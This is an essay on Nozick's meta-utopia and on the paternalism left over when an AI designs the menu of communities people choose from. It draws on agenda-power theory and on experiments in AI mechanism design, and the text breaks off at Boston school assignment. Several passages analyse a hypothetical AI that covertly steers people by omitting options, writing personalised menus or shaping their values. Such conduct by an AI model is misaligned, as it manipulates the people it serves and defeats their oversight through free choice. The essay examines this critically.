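# When an AI Designs the Menu of Communities: Exit Rights and the Paternalism That Remains

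## Choosing among communities, and who draws up the list

A meta-utopia is a society of many communities, each with its own way of life, under common rules that leave people free to join and leave communities. The American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the idea in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The scheme depends on an exit right, which is a person's enforceable right to leave their community and join another that will accept them. People who can always leave don't have to live for long under someone else's idea of the good life.

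Several writers on advanced AI now picture a good future as a world of many communities. Someone would have to keep track of which communities exist, tell people what they are like, and settle where people live before they have chosen anything. A very capable AI would be an obvious candidate. Suppose an AI does all of this, and call it the designer. It locks nobody in, but it may still have a large influence on where people end up. It is an open question whether a right to leave solves this problem, or whether paternalism (roughly, deciding for people for their own good) returns in how the list is drawn up. No AI system has this role today. The arguments come from political philosophy, and the evidence comes from settings where people already draw up lists of options for others, such as pension plans and schools.

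### Worlds that anyone can leave

Nozick began with a difficulty about the phrase "the best of all possible worlds". The world that suits one person best will not suit her neighbour best, so a world that is best for everybody looks out of reach. In his thought experiment, a person imagines a world to live in, with whatever inhabitants she likes, including people who have never existed. The world then exists, and every rational inhabitant has the same power that she has. Any of them may stay, or may imagine a different world and move there, while hers carries on without them. The inhabitants of each new world may do the same. Nozick called a world that everyone may leave an "association", and a world that some inhabitants may not leave an "east-berlin".

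People stop moving when their world is stable, meaning that nobody there can imagine another world that they would prefer and that they believe would itself last. Some people might prefer a world in which everyone else waits on them, but the servants would leave, so imagining it does not make their present world unstable. The definition is circular because it defines stability in terms of stability, but Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, considers the circularity harmless. One can expand the definition into a chain of conditions (either there is no better world, or each better world would lose its people to a still better one that lasts, and so on), although the chain may have no end.

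Nozick drew two conclusions from this, using arguments he called intuitive and overly simple. One is that exploitation does not last. If a ruler lives off ninety-nine subjects, each subject would do better in a world that contained all of them and not him, so they imagine that world and go there. In general, a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would each be better off in an association by themselves. Nozick noted that this resembles the core in game theory, the set of outcomes that no group of players can improve on for all its members by breaking away.

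He also concludes that a newcomer will get about as much from a community as she adds to it, as a worker does in the economist's model of a competitive labour market. If a community would gain 10 units of benefit from her and offers her 6, another that would gain just as much can offer 7, and a rival can then offer 8. No cartel can hold the offers down, because she can always imagine one more community to join the bidding.

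Both conclusions depend on two assumptions, which *Robert Nozick's Framework For Utopia* (2009), a post on the blog Let a Thousand Nations Bloom, states together: emigration is free, and so is creating a new world. Discussions of exit tend to overlook the second. But the ninety-nine subjects have somewhere to go only because they can create it, and the bidding for the newcomer continues only because another bidder can always appear. Without the power to found communities, even a person with a perfect right to leave can go only to places that someone else has provided.

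Nozick also saw a problem in his own model that bears closely on the designer. Whoever imagines a world also imagines its people, and could imagine them as wanting above all to live in that world, "even though in it they are abject slaves". They would be free to leave but never would. Nozick therefore added a restriction that nobody may describe a world and its people in such a way that he knows it to follow that they will most want to live there. The restriction covers causal as well as logical consequences, since a suitable history of conditioning can produce a want as reliably as a stipulation can. It covers only what the imaginer *knows* will follow, because, Nozick argued, a person who doesn't know about such an effect can't exploit it. The rule is mild for humans, who have weak theories of where wants come from, but it would restrict a very capable AI much more if anyone could enforce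 it.

### What survives in the actual world

The real-world counterpart of this model is a wide range of communities that people can enter if the members will have them, leave if they wish, and shape as they like. Nozick called this arrangement the framework, a term that covers both the common rules and whatever body enforces them. He acknowledged that it falls short of the model in several ways. Nobody can create the neighbours they would like, so a community that would suit someone perfectly may never find enough members. Communities interfere with one another and need some means of settling disputes. Learning what other communities exist and what they are like takes effort, and moving costs money. Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, so someone has to enforce freedom of movement. Because the number of communities will always be limited, many people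 will have to settle for the closest fit.

In the model, a person who stays in her community shows that she can think of nothing better that would last. Bader argues that when moving is costly, she may stay because the better place is not worth the move, and a whole society can settle into an arrangement that few of its members think best. So on his account, staying shows that people think their community is best only if nobody coerces them and moving costs nothing. His reasoning extends easily to ignorance, since a person may also stay because she has never heard of the better place.

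Nozick argued, without claiming to prove it, that the framework is better than arrangements that depart further from the model. He did not claim that the framework has the model's virtues, and he allowed that an arrangement close to the model might turn out worse than one quite different from it.

Nozick still held that people may pursue their own vision of the good life with others who share it, but that "no one can impose his own utopian vision upon others". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes his three kinds of utopian. Existential utopians want their kind of community to exist for the people it attracts. Missionary utopians hope to persuade everyone to join but will not use force. Imperialistic utopians are willing to force everyone in. The framework has room for the first two kinds and protects people from the third. In a short restatement,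 *How to understand the concept of liberal utopia* (2026), Bader counts a community as satisfactory only if its members freely remain in it. He adds Nozick's claim that a state which does more than protect this freedom will end up favouring some ways of living over others.

"Let a Thousand Nations Bloom" went further, arguing that how hard a place is to leave matters more morally than how bad it is. On this view, a tyranny that anyone can leave need not hurt anyone. That may be right for an informed adult who can afford to move, but it is much less convincing for a child or for anyone who doesn't know there is somewhere else to go.

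### The list in the Archipelago

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, took up that difficulty in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). His scheme is much like Nozick's but starts from a different worry, that people's surroundings influence their choices. A cigarette billboard forces nobody to smoke, but more people may smoke where there are billboards. When Alexander was on a diet, colleagues kept leaving open boxes of free doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, and he knew he would take one, two or three. Telling him that the choice was his did not help. But allowing a government to ban anything with indirect bad effects would reopen every old quarrel about whose idea of virtue everyone must follow. Alexander proposed instead that people who want to live without such temptations be free to form their own communities.

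In his story, a wizard reveals an uncharted archipelago and gives a free galleon to anyone who can muster enough like-minded friends for a self-sustaining colony. Religious conservatives start colonies with wholesome films, campaigners for social justice start colonies where slurs are unthinkable, and followers of Ayn Rand start colonies with no regulation of business. The wizard then helps them set up a common government, UniGov, which puts down wars between communities and deals with pollution that crosses borders. UniGov also protects communities from unwanted ideas by letting each one decide how much contact it has with outside information and forbidding anyone to force more on it.

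UniGov's most important task is protecting children. Alexander's example is a devout Christian community in which a daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy, ask to leave, and fly out free the next day to a community that suits her. UniGov burns the city if anyone at home puts the slightest pressure on her to stay.

Alexander did not think a free ticket was enough. A child may be too young to know she can leave, or may have learned to think of leaving as a betrayal of her family. So all children, whatever else they study, must take a class from a UniGov representative, who tells them about the other communities, gives them "a basic non-brainwashed view of the world" and explains where to ask for the ticket. The list of communities always starts with the capital, which UniGov itself rules and which counts as an inoffensive, neutral choice for people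 with nowhere particular in mind, and ends with a reminder that anyone who can gather enough support may have a galleon and found a new community.

This is a sensible reply to Nozick's worry about communities that keep their members in ignorance, and something like it seems necessary. But somebody has to write the list, and whoever does will have all the powers that an AI designer would have.

The *menu* is the set of communities that a person can actually join, as presented to her. Alexander gives no rule for which communities the class must cover, and if there are thousands of islands, no class could cover them all, so the menu will leave some out. Nozick once joked that people who dislike his smorgasbord of communities must prefer a one-restaurant town with one item on the menu, but he did not ask who writes the menu when there are many communities. Alexander's remedy is the galleon, which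 amounts to a right to found a community that is not on the menu. This right is much weaker than the free creation in Nozick's model, since it is only for people who can find enough companions, and presumably UniGov judges how many are enough.

The descriptions also involve judgment. "Non-brainwashed" implies a verdict on what a child's parents have taught her, and "neutral" is a generous description of the one community governed by UniGov, which wrote the list. UniGov may be right about both, but the child has little means of checking, especially if she lives in a community that has shut out news from elsewhere, where this class may be the only account of other places she ever hears.

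A *default* is what a person gets without making an active choice. The capital is close to a default because it comes first on the list, is meant for people with no destination in mind, and is the only place that has promised to admit anybody. Strictly speaking, though, the default for the daughter in the Christian community is home, because she stays there if she does nothing. Alexander leaves that starting point to parents. A designer that also decided where to place people, such as new arrivals or adults who had never chosen, would have a power that UniGov uses only in marginal cases.

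*Choice architecture* is the way a choice is laid out, including its order, wording, grouping and default. The open box in the doctors' lounge is a small example. A *nudge* is a change in choice architecture that shifts what people do without removing options or significantly changing the money or effort they require. Closing the lid of the box would be a nudge, but banning doughnuts would not. Moving the capital from the top of the list to the middle would also be a nudge if fewer children went there as a result.

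This does not make UniGov sinister, since a child with a slanted list is far better off than a child with no list. But the right to leave does not protect her against the slant, because she is free to go to every community on the list. Whoever writes a slanted list also has no obvious place in Nozick's classification of utopians. This person forces nobody, unlike the imperialist, and need not argue openly for anything, unlike the missionary.

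### The return of meta-utopia, and the case for giving an AI the work

Meta-utopia has found new readers among people who think about life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, calls for a "viatopia", an intermediate stage from which society has good prospects of reaching one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. He names Nozick's meta-utopia and Alexander's Archipelago as possible versions, alongside his own proposal, in which free individual choice lets the best societies win out over time. For Nozick, exit chiefly protects people from imposition, though he also valued the experiments it makes possible. For MacAskill, people's moves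 are also supposed to provide evidence about which societies are good. That evidence is weaker if whoever lays out the choice has been steering people, since a community might grow only because it was listed first.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats "liberal pluralist futures" as one of five broad families of hopeful vision. These futures centre on opposition to domination, which in political philosophy means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that power is used. Exit rights enforce this opposition, because nobody can trap people in a utopia they are able to leave. The survey applies this argument above all to superintelligent AIs that are sure they have found the correct values. It also concedes that someone has to back exit rights with force, and that people could not exit from that enforcer's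 power.

Max Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, makes the largest claim for the revival, calling meta-utopia arguably the closest thing to a consensus view of a desirable society after AGI. He means a consensus among a few related groups (effective altruists, rationalists, and researchers on AI alignment and on progress), so it is little evidence of what anyone else wants. He also finds that hardly anyone has examined how such a world would run. He is firmer than most about the right to found new societies. He argues that a "true right of exit" requires both freedom to move between existing societies and some way for groups who dislike every option to create a new one. By that standard, he judges the present world, with its guarded borders and lack of unclaimed land, to be nearer to a meta-dystopia.

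Much of the reason for handing the design to an AI lies in Nozick's own list of real-world problems. People do not know which communities exist, and they cannot easily find others who want to live as they do. The survey describes AI agents as cheap, tireless representatives that could find partners, establish facts and negotiate on a person's behalf, which would bring the actual world somewhat closer to the model. People are also inconsistent, short-sighted and poor at saying what they want. An AI with a deep model of human psychology might work out what a person would endorse on reflection better than she could express it herself. With thousands of communities to choose from, a short list from such an adviser would be useful, and most people would probably accept it.

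An AI might also escape an objection to human planners. The Stanford Encyclopedia interprets Nozick as holding that nobody knows enough to design one society for everybody, or even a range of communities in which most people would find a fulfilling one. A capable enough AI could make that false. But Nozick had a further doubt, which he raised in a footnote: no person or group he knew of could draw up an adequate blueprint for a society, "much less be trusted to do so". More knowledge does not obviously help there. It may make matters worse, since a model of a person's mind that lets an AI guess what she would like would also let it change what she likes. The survey acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish an AI that represents someone's preferences from one that subtly shapes them. Ramsahoye describes AI nudging that steers how a population thinks and what it values while people experience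 the result as voluntary. In the extreme case, he imagines states that produce members whose values fit the state from the start, so that they never wish to leave. Nozick's thought experiment has a rule that excludes such contented slaves, but no such rule applies here.

The survey describes a conflict of principle between liberal pluralism and an AI that works out what humanity really wants and acts on the answer. Liberal pluralism denies that any agent has the authority to settle values for other people, and such an AI would have that authority. An AI that only designs a menu of communities claims less, because anyone may decline what it offers. But to decide what to offer people and in what order, it has to use some estimate of what is good for them or what they would want, and they will seldom see that estimate.

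All this is speculation, since no AI currently fills this role. Ramsahoye comes nearest to a concrete plan. He suggests that the Internet Government, the Society Library's proposed platform for debate between worldviews, could add AI agents to represent cultures and so become a variation on UniGov. He says the project is still at an early concept stage. Its agents would also speak for whole cultures in a kind of parliament, and he does not propose that they advise individuals on where to live.

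## Deciding which communities exist

Ana, Ben and Cy have to choose where to live. Ana values life in community W at 9 and life in X at 6. Ben values Y at 8 and X at 5. Cy values Z at 9 and X at 7. None of them values the others' favourites. The designer could offer all of these communities, but it offers only X and another called V, which everybody values at 1. All three move to X and never leave, though they are free to do so at any time.

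The exit right has worked perfectly here. Ana is free to leave X, and if it became bad enough she could move to V the next day. But she is 3 worse off than she would have been in W, Ben is 3 worse off than in Y, and Cy is 2 worse off than in Z, and none of them can recover the loss by leaving. A right to leave guarantees a person only the best community on her menu, and the designer decides how good that is. If the designer had replaced X with a community worth 2 to each of them, they would have gone there and stayed. Making exit easier or quicker would not help, because Ana could still only choose from her menu, and W isn't on it.

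The calculation is the same whether the designer left W out because it thought W was bad for Ana or because it never considered W. X also passes Bader's test for a satisfactory community, because its members freely remain in it, but their staying is evidence only that X is better than V.

### What a founding right would guarantee

Suppose that anyone may also found a community that is not on the menu, at a cost of c, measured in the same units as the values. Call the value of a person's favourite community b and the value of the best one on her menu m. She can stay with m, or she can found her favourite and end up with b − c. She will take whichever is larger, so her loss from the omission is

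b − max(m, b − c) = min(b − m, c).

However badly the designer chooses, nobody loses more than c, the cost of founding a community. This result doesn't require comparing Ana's units with Ben's, since each person weighs the cost only against her own values. If the cost differs from person to person, nobody loses more than her own cost.

With c at 2.5, the example comes out as follows.

| | Favourite | Best on the menu | Loss without founding | With founding at 2.5 | Loss |
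|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | W, 9 | X, 6 | 3 | Founds W, gets 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Ben | Y, 8 | X, 5 | 3 | Founds Y, gets 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Cy | Z, 9 | X, 7 | 2 | Stays in X, gets 7 | 2 |

The improvement is small, half a point each for Ana and Ben and nothing for Cy, who already has 7 and would have 6.5 if he founded Z. Its size depends on c. If c is zero, omissions stop mattering, as in Nozick's thought experiment, where people create a world just by imagining it. If c is above 3, none of the three would use the right. Between those values, a designer that knew c could leave out any community that people would miss by less than c, and nobody would react. An observer could not distinguish Cy's contentment in X from that of someone who has exactly what he wants.

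Nozick made much the same observation about packages of any kind, including communities. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he wrote that a person will put up with a package's imperfections when no better one is worth the extra burden to him, including the trouble of getting enough other people to take part. He also gave everyone the right to start any sort of community compatible with the framework. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* infers the freedom to leave an unsuitable community from this right to start one, which seems the correct order of inference.

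### Communities that nobody thinks of, or that nobody can start alone

The bound assumes that Ana knows about W. If she has never thought of a place like W, she will not found it at a cost of 2.5, or even at no cost, and she goes on losing 3 without noticing. So the bound guarantees only that nobody loses more than c compared with the best community *she can think of*. This is a serious limitation, because people mostly get their ideas of how to live from the ways of living around them. Someone who has only seen X and V may think that a slightly better X is the most she could ask for.

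It also assumes that Ana can found W by herself, but one person can hardly found a community. Suppose that W costs 250 to set up, that the founders split the cost equally, and that each gains 3 by moving there. If a hundred people have Ana's tastes, each pays 2.5 and they all go. If only eighty do, each would have to pay a little over 3.1, so nobody goes and all eighty stay in X. Even the hundred might stay if each doubted that the other ninety-nine would turn up. People who arrive after the founding also get W without paying for it, so everybody has a reason to let somebody else go first.

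Some people can't found the community they want because the companions they need don't exist. Nozick considered a case in which almost everyone wants to live in communist communities, so no other kind can survive and the one person who objects has to conform. He held that nobody has wronged this person, who has no right to other people's help in living differently. That may be so, but the right to found a community still protects people with common tastes much better than people with rare ones.

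Founding a community can also hurt the people who stay. Suppose X is worth 7 to Cy while Ana and Ben live there, but 4 once they leave. He would then found Z after all and end up with 6.5. The bound still holds, since he is 2.5 short of his favourite, but he is worse off than he was when nobody could found a community.

The designer has a good deal of influence over how hard it is to found a community. An AI that knows where the hundred people like Ana live could introduce them to one another, which would remove most of the difficulty of founding W. If it says nothing, each of them may believe that she is the only one. So a formal founding right, whatever institutions support it, leaves the designer with some power to omit communities, because the designer can also withhold information about people.

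### Power over the alternatives

Political scientists wrote about this kind of power long before anyone thought of giving it to a machine. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He was writing about American party politics, where many possible conflicts never become public ones, and whoever chooses which conflict the country has gains a large advantage in it.

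Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz developed the point in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Some of their colleagues measured power by observing contested decisions and recording who got their way, as Robert Dahl had done in New Haven. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a person also has power if he can keep a question from coming up. Someone who applied the older method to X would conclude that the designer had no power, because it never overruled anybody and Ana, Ben and Cy each got the option they picked.

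Bachrach and Baratz still expected a careful researcher to find a grievance, perhaps one that a person had decided not to raise, but Ana may not have one. Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), argued that the most effective power prevents grievances by influencing what people think is possible. This describes Ana's situation fairly well if she has never imagined W. But Lukes's view requires someone to say what Ana would have wanted under better conditions, so an outside critic of the designer would be making the same sort of guess about her as the designer does.

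Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modeled agenda power mathematically in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fixed fallback level. Suppose the deciding voter wants a budget of 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending by the same amount equally. If the fallback is 80, she will accept anything up to 120, which is no further from her ideal than 80 is. If the fallback is 40, she will accept up to 160. The worse the fallback is for her, the more the official can spend, even though she is free to say no and nobody deceives her. Romer and Rosenthal later looked for this effect in Oregon, where school districts put their budgets to local votes, and found that spending patterns fitted the model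 better than the assumption that voters get what they want.

V is the fallback in Ana's case. Because V is worth only 1, the designer can draw people into any community worth more than 1, so it can make X popular without improving it. If the designer had to replace V with a community worth 5.5 to everyone, Ben would leave X. A founding right also improves the fallback. Once Ana can found W and get 6.5, the designer has to offer her more than 6.5 if it wants her to live where it has chosen.

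Romer and Rosenthal's official makes one proposal to a whole electorate and needs a majority for it. An AI designer could write a separate menu for each person. It would then need no majority and would only have to offer each person something slightly better than their own fallback, which an AI that knew people well could judge closely. A personalised menu therefore gives its designer more power over people than a public menu does. With a public menu, Ana might at least hear about W because it was listed for somebody else.

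### How much freedom a menu offers

If omission is a kind of power, it would help to measure how much freedom a menu leaves. Counting the options is the obvious way, and there is a surprisingly strong argument for it. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu set out three conditions for ranking menus by the freedom they offer, regardless of how much people like the options. First, all menus with a single option offer the same freedom, namely none. Second, a menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of the two. Third, adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

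Together, the conditions allow only one ranking, by the number of options, though each sounds harmless on its own. For example, the designer's menu of X and V offers exactly as much freedom as a menu of W and Y, because both offer as much as a third menu, W and V. X alone and W alone offer the same freedom, so when V is added to each, X and V offer as much as W and V. V alone and Y alone also offer the same freedom, so when W is added to each, W and V offer as much as W and Y. The same steps work for any two menus of equal size.

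This is hard to accept, and Pattanaik and Xu did not accept it themselves. In their example, one person can only travel by train and another can only drive a blue car, so neither has any more choice than the other. If both are then offered a red car, the first person seems clearly to have more freedom, because she can choose between a train and a car while the second can only choose between two cars. The third condition is therefore wrong, since how much a new option adds depends on how similar it is to the existing ones. A designer required to offer a minimum number of communities could comply by offering ten copies of X with different coloured front doors.

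Giving near-duplicates less weight could repair the count, but somebody has to decide which communities are near-duplicates. Two religious settlements that disagree about baptism may look identical to an outsider but very different to their members. If the designer makes these judgments, it regains some of the control that the measure was meant to limit. Amartya Sen raised a separate objection to counting, that a choice among three terrible things gives a person less freedom than a choice among three good ones. V would add a good deal to Ana's freedom by Pattanaik and Xu's count, but almost nothing by any standard that takes into account what V is like.

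Joseph Raz offered a different sort of standard in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He held that people lead autonomous lives only if they have an adequate range of options. His example of an inadequate range is a man who has fallen into a pit. The man has enough food to live on and can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear, but he has no control over anything that matters. An adequate range has to include options with large and lasting consequences as well as trivial ones. The options must also differ significantly, and enough of them must be good that choosing one means giving up another worth having. The menu of X and V and the menu of ten copies both fail this test, while a menu of W, X and Y might pass.

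Raz's standard does not require that W be on the menu, though. The designer could offer an adequate range and still leave out the one community that Ana would have loved. This seems right up to a point, because every menu leaves out nearly all the communities somebody might imagine, and it would be strange to say that each absence wrongs someone. But it means that an adequate range and a founding right protect against different things. The range helps the person who can't imagine anything better than what she has seen, while the founding right helps the person who can imagine it and knows that it is missing.

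### Designing and filtering

Nozick had his own reasons for opposing communities designed in advance. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* distinguishes design devices, in which someone works out the best society and everybody then builds it, from filter devices, in which people start with many candidates and reject the bad ones. Nozick asked readers to imagine cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and then to consider whether the reasons we smile at them don't also apply to us.

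Nozick's framework is a filter. People try living in various communities and leave or alter the ones they don't like, so some communities empty out while others grow and are copied. He thought that filters suit designers with limited knowledge, because it usually takes less knowledge to recognise a failure than to construct a success. The process can also improve over time, because better surviving communities give people better ideas for new ones and make them harder to please. Unlike biological evolution, it can easily return to an idea rejected long ago, since people keep records and may want to try the idea again when conditions have changed.

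Nozick noted that the outcome of any filter depends on what the filter rejects and which candidates go into it. Exit affects only what the filter rejects. Nozick let anybody supply the candidates, and his list of likely founders begins with "visionaries and crackpots, maniacs and saints". In his scheme, thousands of people design communities independently, and nobody decides whose designs people get to try.

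With an AI designer, every candidate community would come from one source, while the rest of Nozick's scheme stayed the same. People would still move around and weak communities would still close, so an observer might think his filter was working. The designer could learn from people's departures which of its communities they liked least, and offer better ones. But it could never learn from departures that people would have preferred something it had not offered. Nozick's rule that nobody may exclude a community on paternalistic grounds would not address this, because the rule is against forbidding communities, and a designer that leaves one off the list has not forbidden it.

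Nozick's doubts about what human planners know might not apply to a very capable AI, but two of his other arguments depend less on the designer's limits. He held that nobody can tell in advance who will have the best ideas, and that ideas must actually be tried out, "not merely simulated on a computer", because some come only from watching what has grown up unplanned. An AI that consulted everyone and encouraged experiments it expected to fail could accommodate both arguments, but it would then be closer to running Nozick's filter than to writing a menu.

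A footnote by Nozick on genetic engineering suggests what that other role might look like. He complained that biologists tend to ask which types of person they ought to produce. He imagined instead a "genetic supermarket" that would meet prospective parents' individual specifications within certain moral limits, and he thought its great virtue was that no central decision would fix what future people are like. Whether or not it is a good policy for babies, the arrangement carries over to communities. People would describe the community they wanted, and the AI would look for others who wanted the same and help them set it up. The AI would be lowering c, whereas a designer that writes the menu chooses m. It would still have some discretion over the moral limits and over whose requests it met first, but Ana could get W by asking for it.

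### The case for supplying options

The weak point of leaving everything to founders is that Ana has to know what to ask for. In *The Utopian Promise of Private Law*, the legal theorist Hanoch Dagan argues that Nozick's ideal of many ways of life needs someone to supply them actively. He likes the ideal of a framework for utopias much more than the minimal state Nozick attached to it. Nozick conceded that people in his framework might stagnate, but was content so long as they were free to experiment. Dagan thinks that this freedom, in the form of property rights and freedom of contract, does not produce enough variety.

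One of his reasons is practical. People who want to share a home, a business or a life on unusual terms become vulnerable to each other. Each may know things the other does not, either may hold out for more once the other is committed, and both may be too optimistic to plan for trouble. A court that only enforced their written agreement would leave most of these risks in place. The laws of partnership, marriage and trusts provide protections suited to each relationship, and without them many people would not dare to begin. In the terms of the example, a ready-made legal form greatly reduces c.

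Dagan's other reason is that many arrangements people take for granted are available only because the law has given them a name and a standard shape. In a society that had never had the idea of a trustee, for example, people would face what he calls "obstacles of the imagination" before they faced the cost of drafting an agreement. Putting W on the menu helps in the case where the founding right failed Ana completely, because she no longer has to invent W herself.

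He concludes that the state must offer, for each major area of life, several forms that rest on really different values. In commerce it can mostly wait for businesses to ask for new forms, because they can make money from them. In work, home and intimate life, he doesn't trust demand to produce every form people would want. He also points out that people choose how to own a home, how to work and whom to live with, and that these choices need not match. A menu of only complete ways of life leaves out every combination the designer didn't think to bundle, so someone who wants the work of X and the family life of W has to give up one of them.

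If Dagan is right, a designer that listed only what people requested would also fail them, so doing as little as possible is not the safest course. But his argument requires more design and leaves the designer to judge which options are different enough and good enough to count. He acknowledges in a footnote that a larger repertoire might sometimes make people less free, and that one can fairly question whether any actual institution is competent to do the job. An AI designer's duty to supply options seems most convincing when people can add to them. Property law gives some idea of how this can work, since it offers a limited number of standard forms at any one time, and Dagan wants wide freedom of contract alongside them.

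### When people move between two institutions

The best-known experimental study of how people choose among institutions when they can move freely is *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. They put 84 students into populations of twelve for thirty rounds. At the start of each round, every student chose one of two institutions. In both, members could pay money into a common fund, which the experimenters increased by 60 per cent and divided equally among the members of that institution, whether or not they had paid in. In one, members could then spend money to reward or punish one another. Between rounds, the students could see how people in both institutions had behaved and what they had earned.

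At first only about a third of the players chose the institution with punishment. Then contributions collapsed in the institution without punishment, as they usually do in such games, while players in the punishing institution came to contribute nearly everything they had. Players noticed this and switched, and by the last round more than nine in ten were in the institution with punishment.

This is a small-scale example of Nozick's filter working. But if a designer had asked the players at the outset what they wanted and offered only the majority's choice, it would have left out the institution that nearly all of them later preferred. Nobody would have left, since there would have been nowhere to go, and the designer could have cited the initial choices as proof that it had given people what they wanted. If it had omitted the other institution instead, the players would have lost little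 in the end, although they would not have known it. First preferences seem to be a poor guide to what belongs on a menu when people have not yet lived with the options.

The result is less comfortable for anyone who values variety, because other people's freedom to leave effectively removed one of the options. The few who still preferred a community without punishment could choose it in the last round, but with so few members its common fund was worth very little. The result also shows only that punishment beat one rival, which does badly in almost every laboratory. The experimenters had chosen both institutions, and the players could not propose a third.

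### An AI that designs the rules

In the experiment that comes closest to an AI designer, players could not propose options either, though an AI supplied one. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team mostly from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained an AI to invent a rule for sharing out money and then had people vote on it. Groups of four played a similar game, in which contributions to a common fund grew by 60 per cent. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same smaller sum, between 2 and 8 coins, though in some groups all four received 10. A rule then divided the fund among them.

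The researchers first recorded how people played under a variety of rules, and trained small neural networks to imitate them. The AI then tested rules on these virtual players, adjusting its own to win as many of their votes as it could. Finally, real people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted for the one they would rather play again. Their votes set the odds of each rule being used in a last, paid block of rounds, so they had no reason to vote tactically.

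The AI's rule won 513 of 776 votes (66.2 per cent) against equal shares for everyone, and 450 of 740 (60.8 per cent) against a rule that returned each player's contribution plus its growth. The closest contest was with a rule that paid people according to the fraction of their coins they had contributed, so that a poor player who gave everything did as well as a rich one who did the same. The AI's rule won 951 of those 1,744 votes (54.5 per cent), but had no reliable lead when starting wealth was most unequal. It was similar to this last rule, but gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of what they had. The AI's rule also won 62.4 per cent of votes against human referees, whom the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid according to the votes they won.

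This is respectable evidence that an AI can invent an institution people like, but weaker evidence that people would choose that institution from everything they might have had. In each vote the players saw two rules, and the researchers had picked both the rivals and the space of rules they came from. Saetra et al. (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, objected to the name "Democratic AI", arguing that the work is essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. The objection is fair, since choosing between two options that someone else has drawn up is a small part of democracy. Koster and colleagues themselves said that their results do not support "AI government" and that a method built on majorities could neglect minorities. They saw the method as a way to develop policies that elected officials would then decide whether to use.

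A later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), had an AI aim for the largest total gains for players instead of for their votes. The AI handed out resources from a shared pool to four players, who could keep what they got or return some of it to the pool, where it grew by 40 per cent. The first experiment had 160 groups, forty for each of four rules. When everyone received equal shares, the pool usually ran out, and all four players were still active at the end in only 5 per cent of games. When shares depended on what each player had last returned, 60 per cent of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players, because anyone who once returned nothing received nothing from then on. The AI's rule produced a total gain about 150 per cent higher than this second rule. Under the AI's rule, 65 per cent of games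 lasted to the end, and in 55 per cent of those all four players were still taking part. The AI gave nothing for a few rounds to players who returned nothing, then made them a generous offer to bring them back in.

The follow-up experiments bear more directly on omission. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) studied the AI's behaviour and wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule rewarded contributors while the pool was low and shared equally once it was nearly full. Players then earned slightly more under a retrained AI than under the simple rule, but the earnings were less equal. They clearly preferred the simple rule, finding it fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. In at least one of the experiments, the researchers had explained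 the simple rule to the players in advance, which may account for some of its appeal.

An AI that pursued the players' total gains and also controlled the menu would have had no reason to offer this rule. It was available only because people outside the system worked out what the AI was doing and built an alternative. The gap between the two rules was modest, and the players were dividing small sums over half an hour, so the result shouldn't be given too much weight. Still, the AI did well by its own measure, which left out something the players wanted.

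In these experiments, the virtual players closely predicted how real players behaved, even under the simple rule, which had played no part in their training. At least for games, this counts against Nozick's demand that people try ideas out rather than simulate them. But in the 2022 study the researchers also trained a version of the AI on perfectly rational virtual players that had learned nothing from human data. When starting wealth was unequal, its rule paid out mostly to the three poorer players, and the rich player soon stopped contributing, which hurt everyone. The version trained on human behaviour won 57.2 per cent of the votes against it. So simulation did well when the researchers had thousands of records of people in very similar situations, but no such records exist for a way of life that no one has yet lived.

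Researchers have continued to widen the range of rules an AI can search. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, review work on auctions, taxes and redistribution. They argue that traditional methods are limited by the researcher's imagination, because someone has to choose by hand which kinds of rule to consider, whereas a neural network can search an almost unlimited set. They caution that the conclusions are only as good as the model of the people who will live under the rules. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the approach to players who share resources only with their neighbours in a network. The study again reduced what the AI learned to simpler rules, which protect people at the edges of the network from poverty and stop the best-connected from accumulating too much.

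These studies partly address Dagan's worry about imagination, since an AI may come up with arrangements that no person would have thought of. But they don't limit the power to omit, because in all of them the AI searches a vast number of rules and the people see only one or two.

### Boston's school menus

Since 2014, an algorithm has written the menus of schools that Boston families choose from. Before then the city had three large zones for its younger pupils, and parents could apply to any school in their zone, which meant long lists and long bus rides. City officials proposed replacing the three zones with more, smaller ones. Peng Shi, a doctoral student at MIT who had been attending the public meetings, suggested dropping zones and computing a separate list for each home address.

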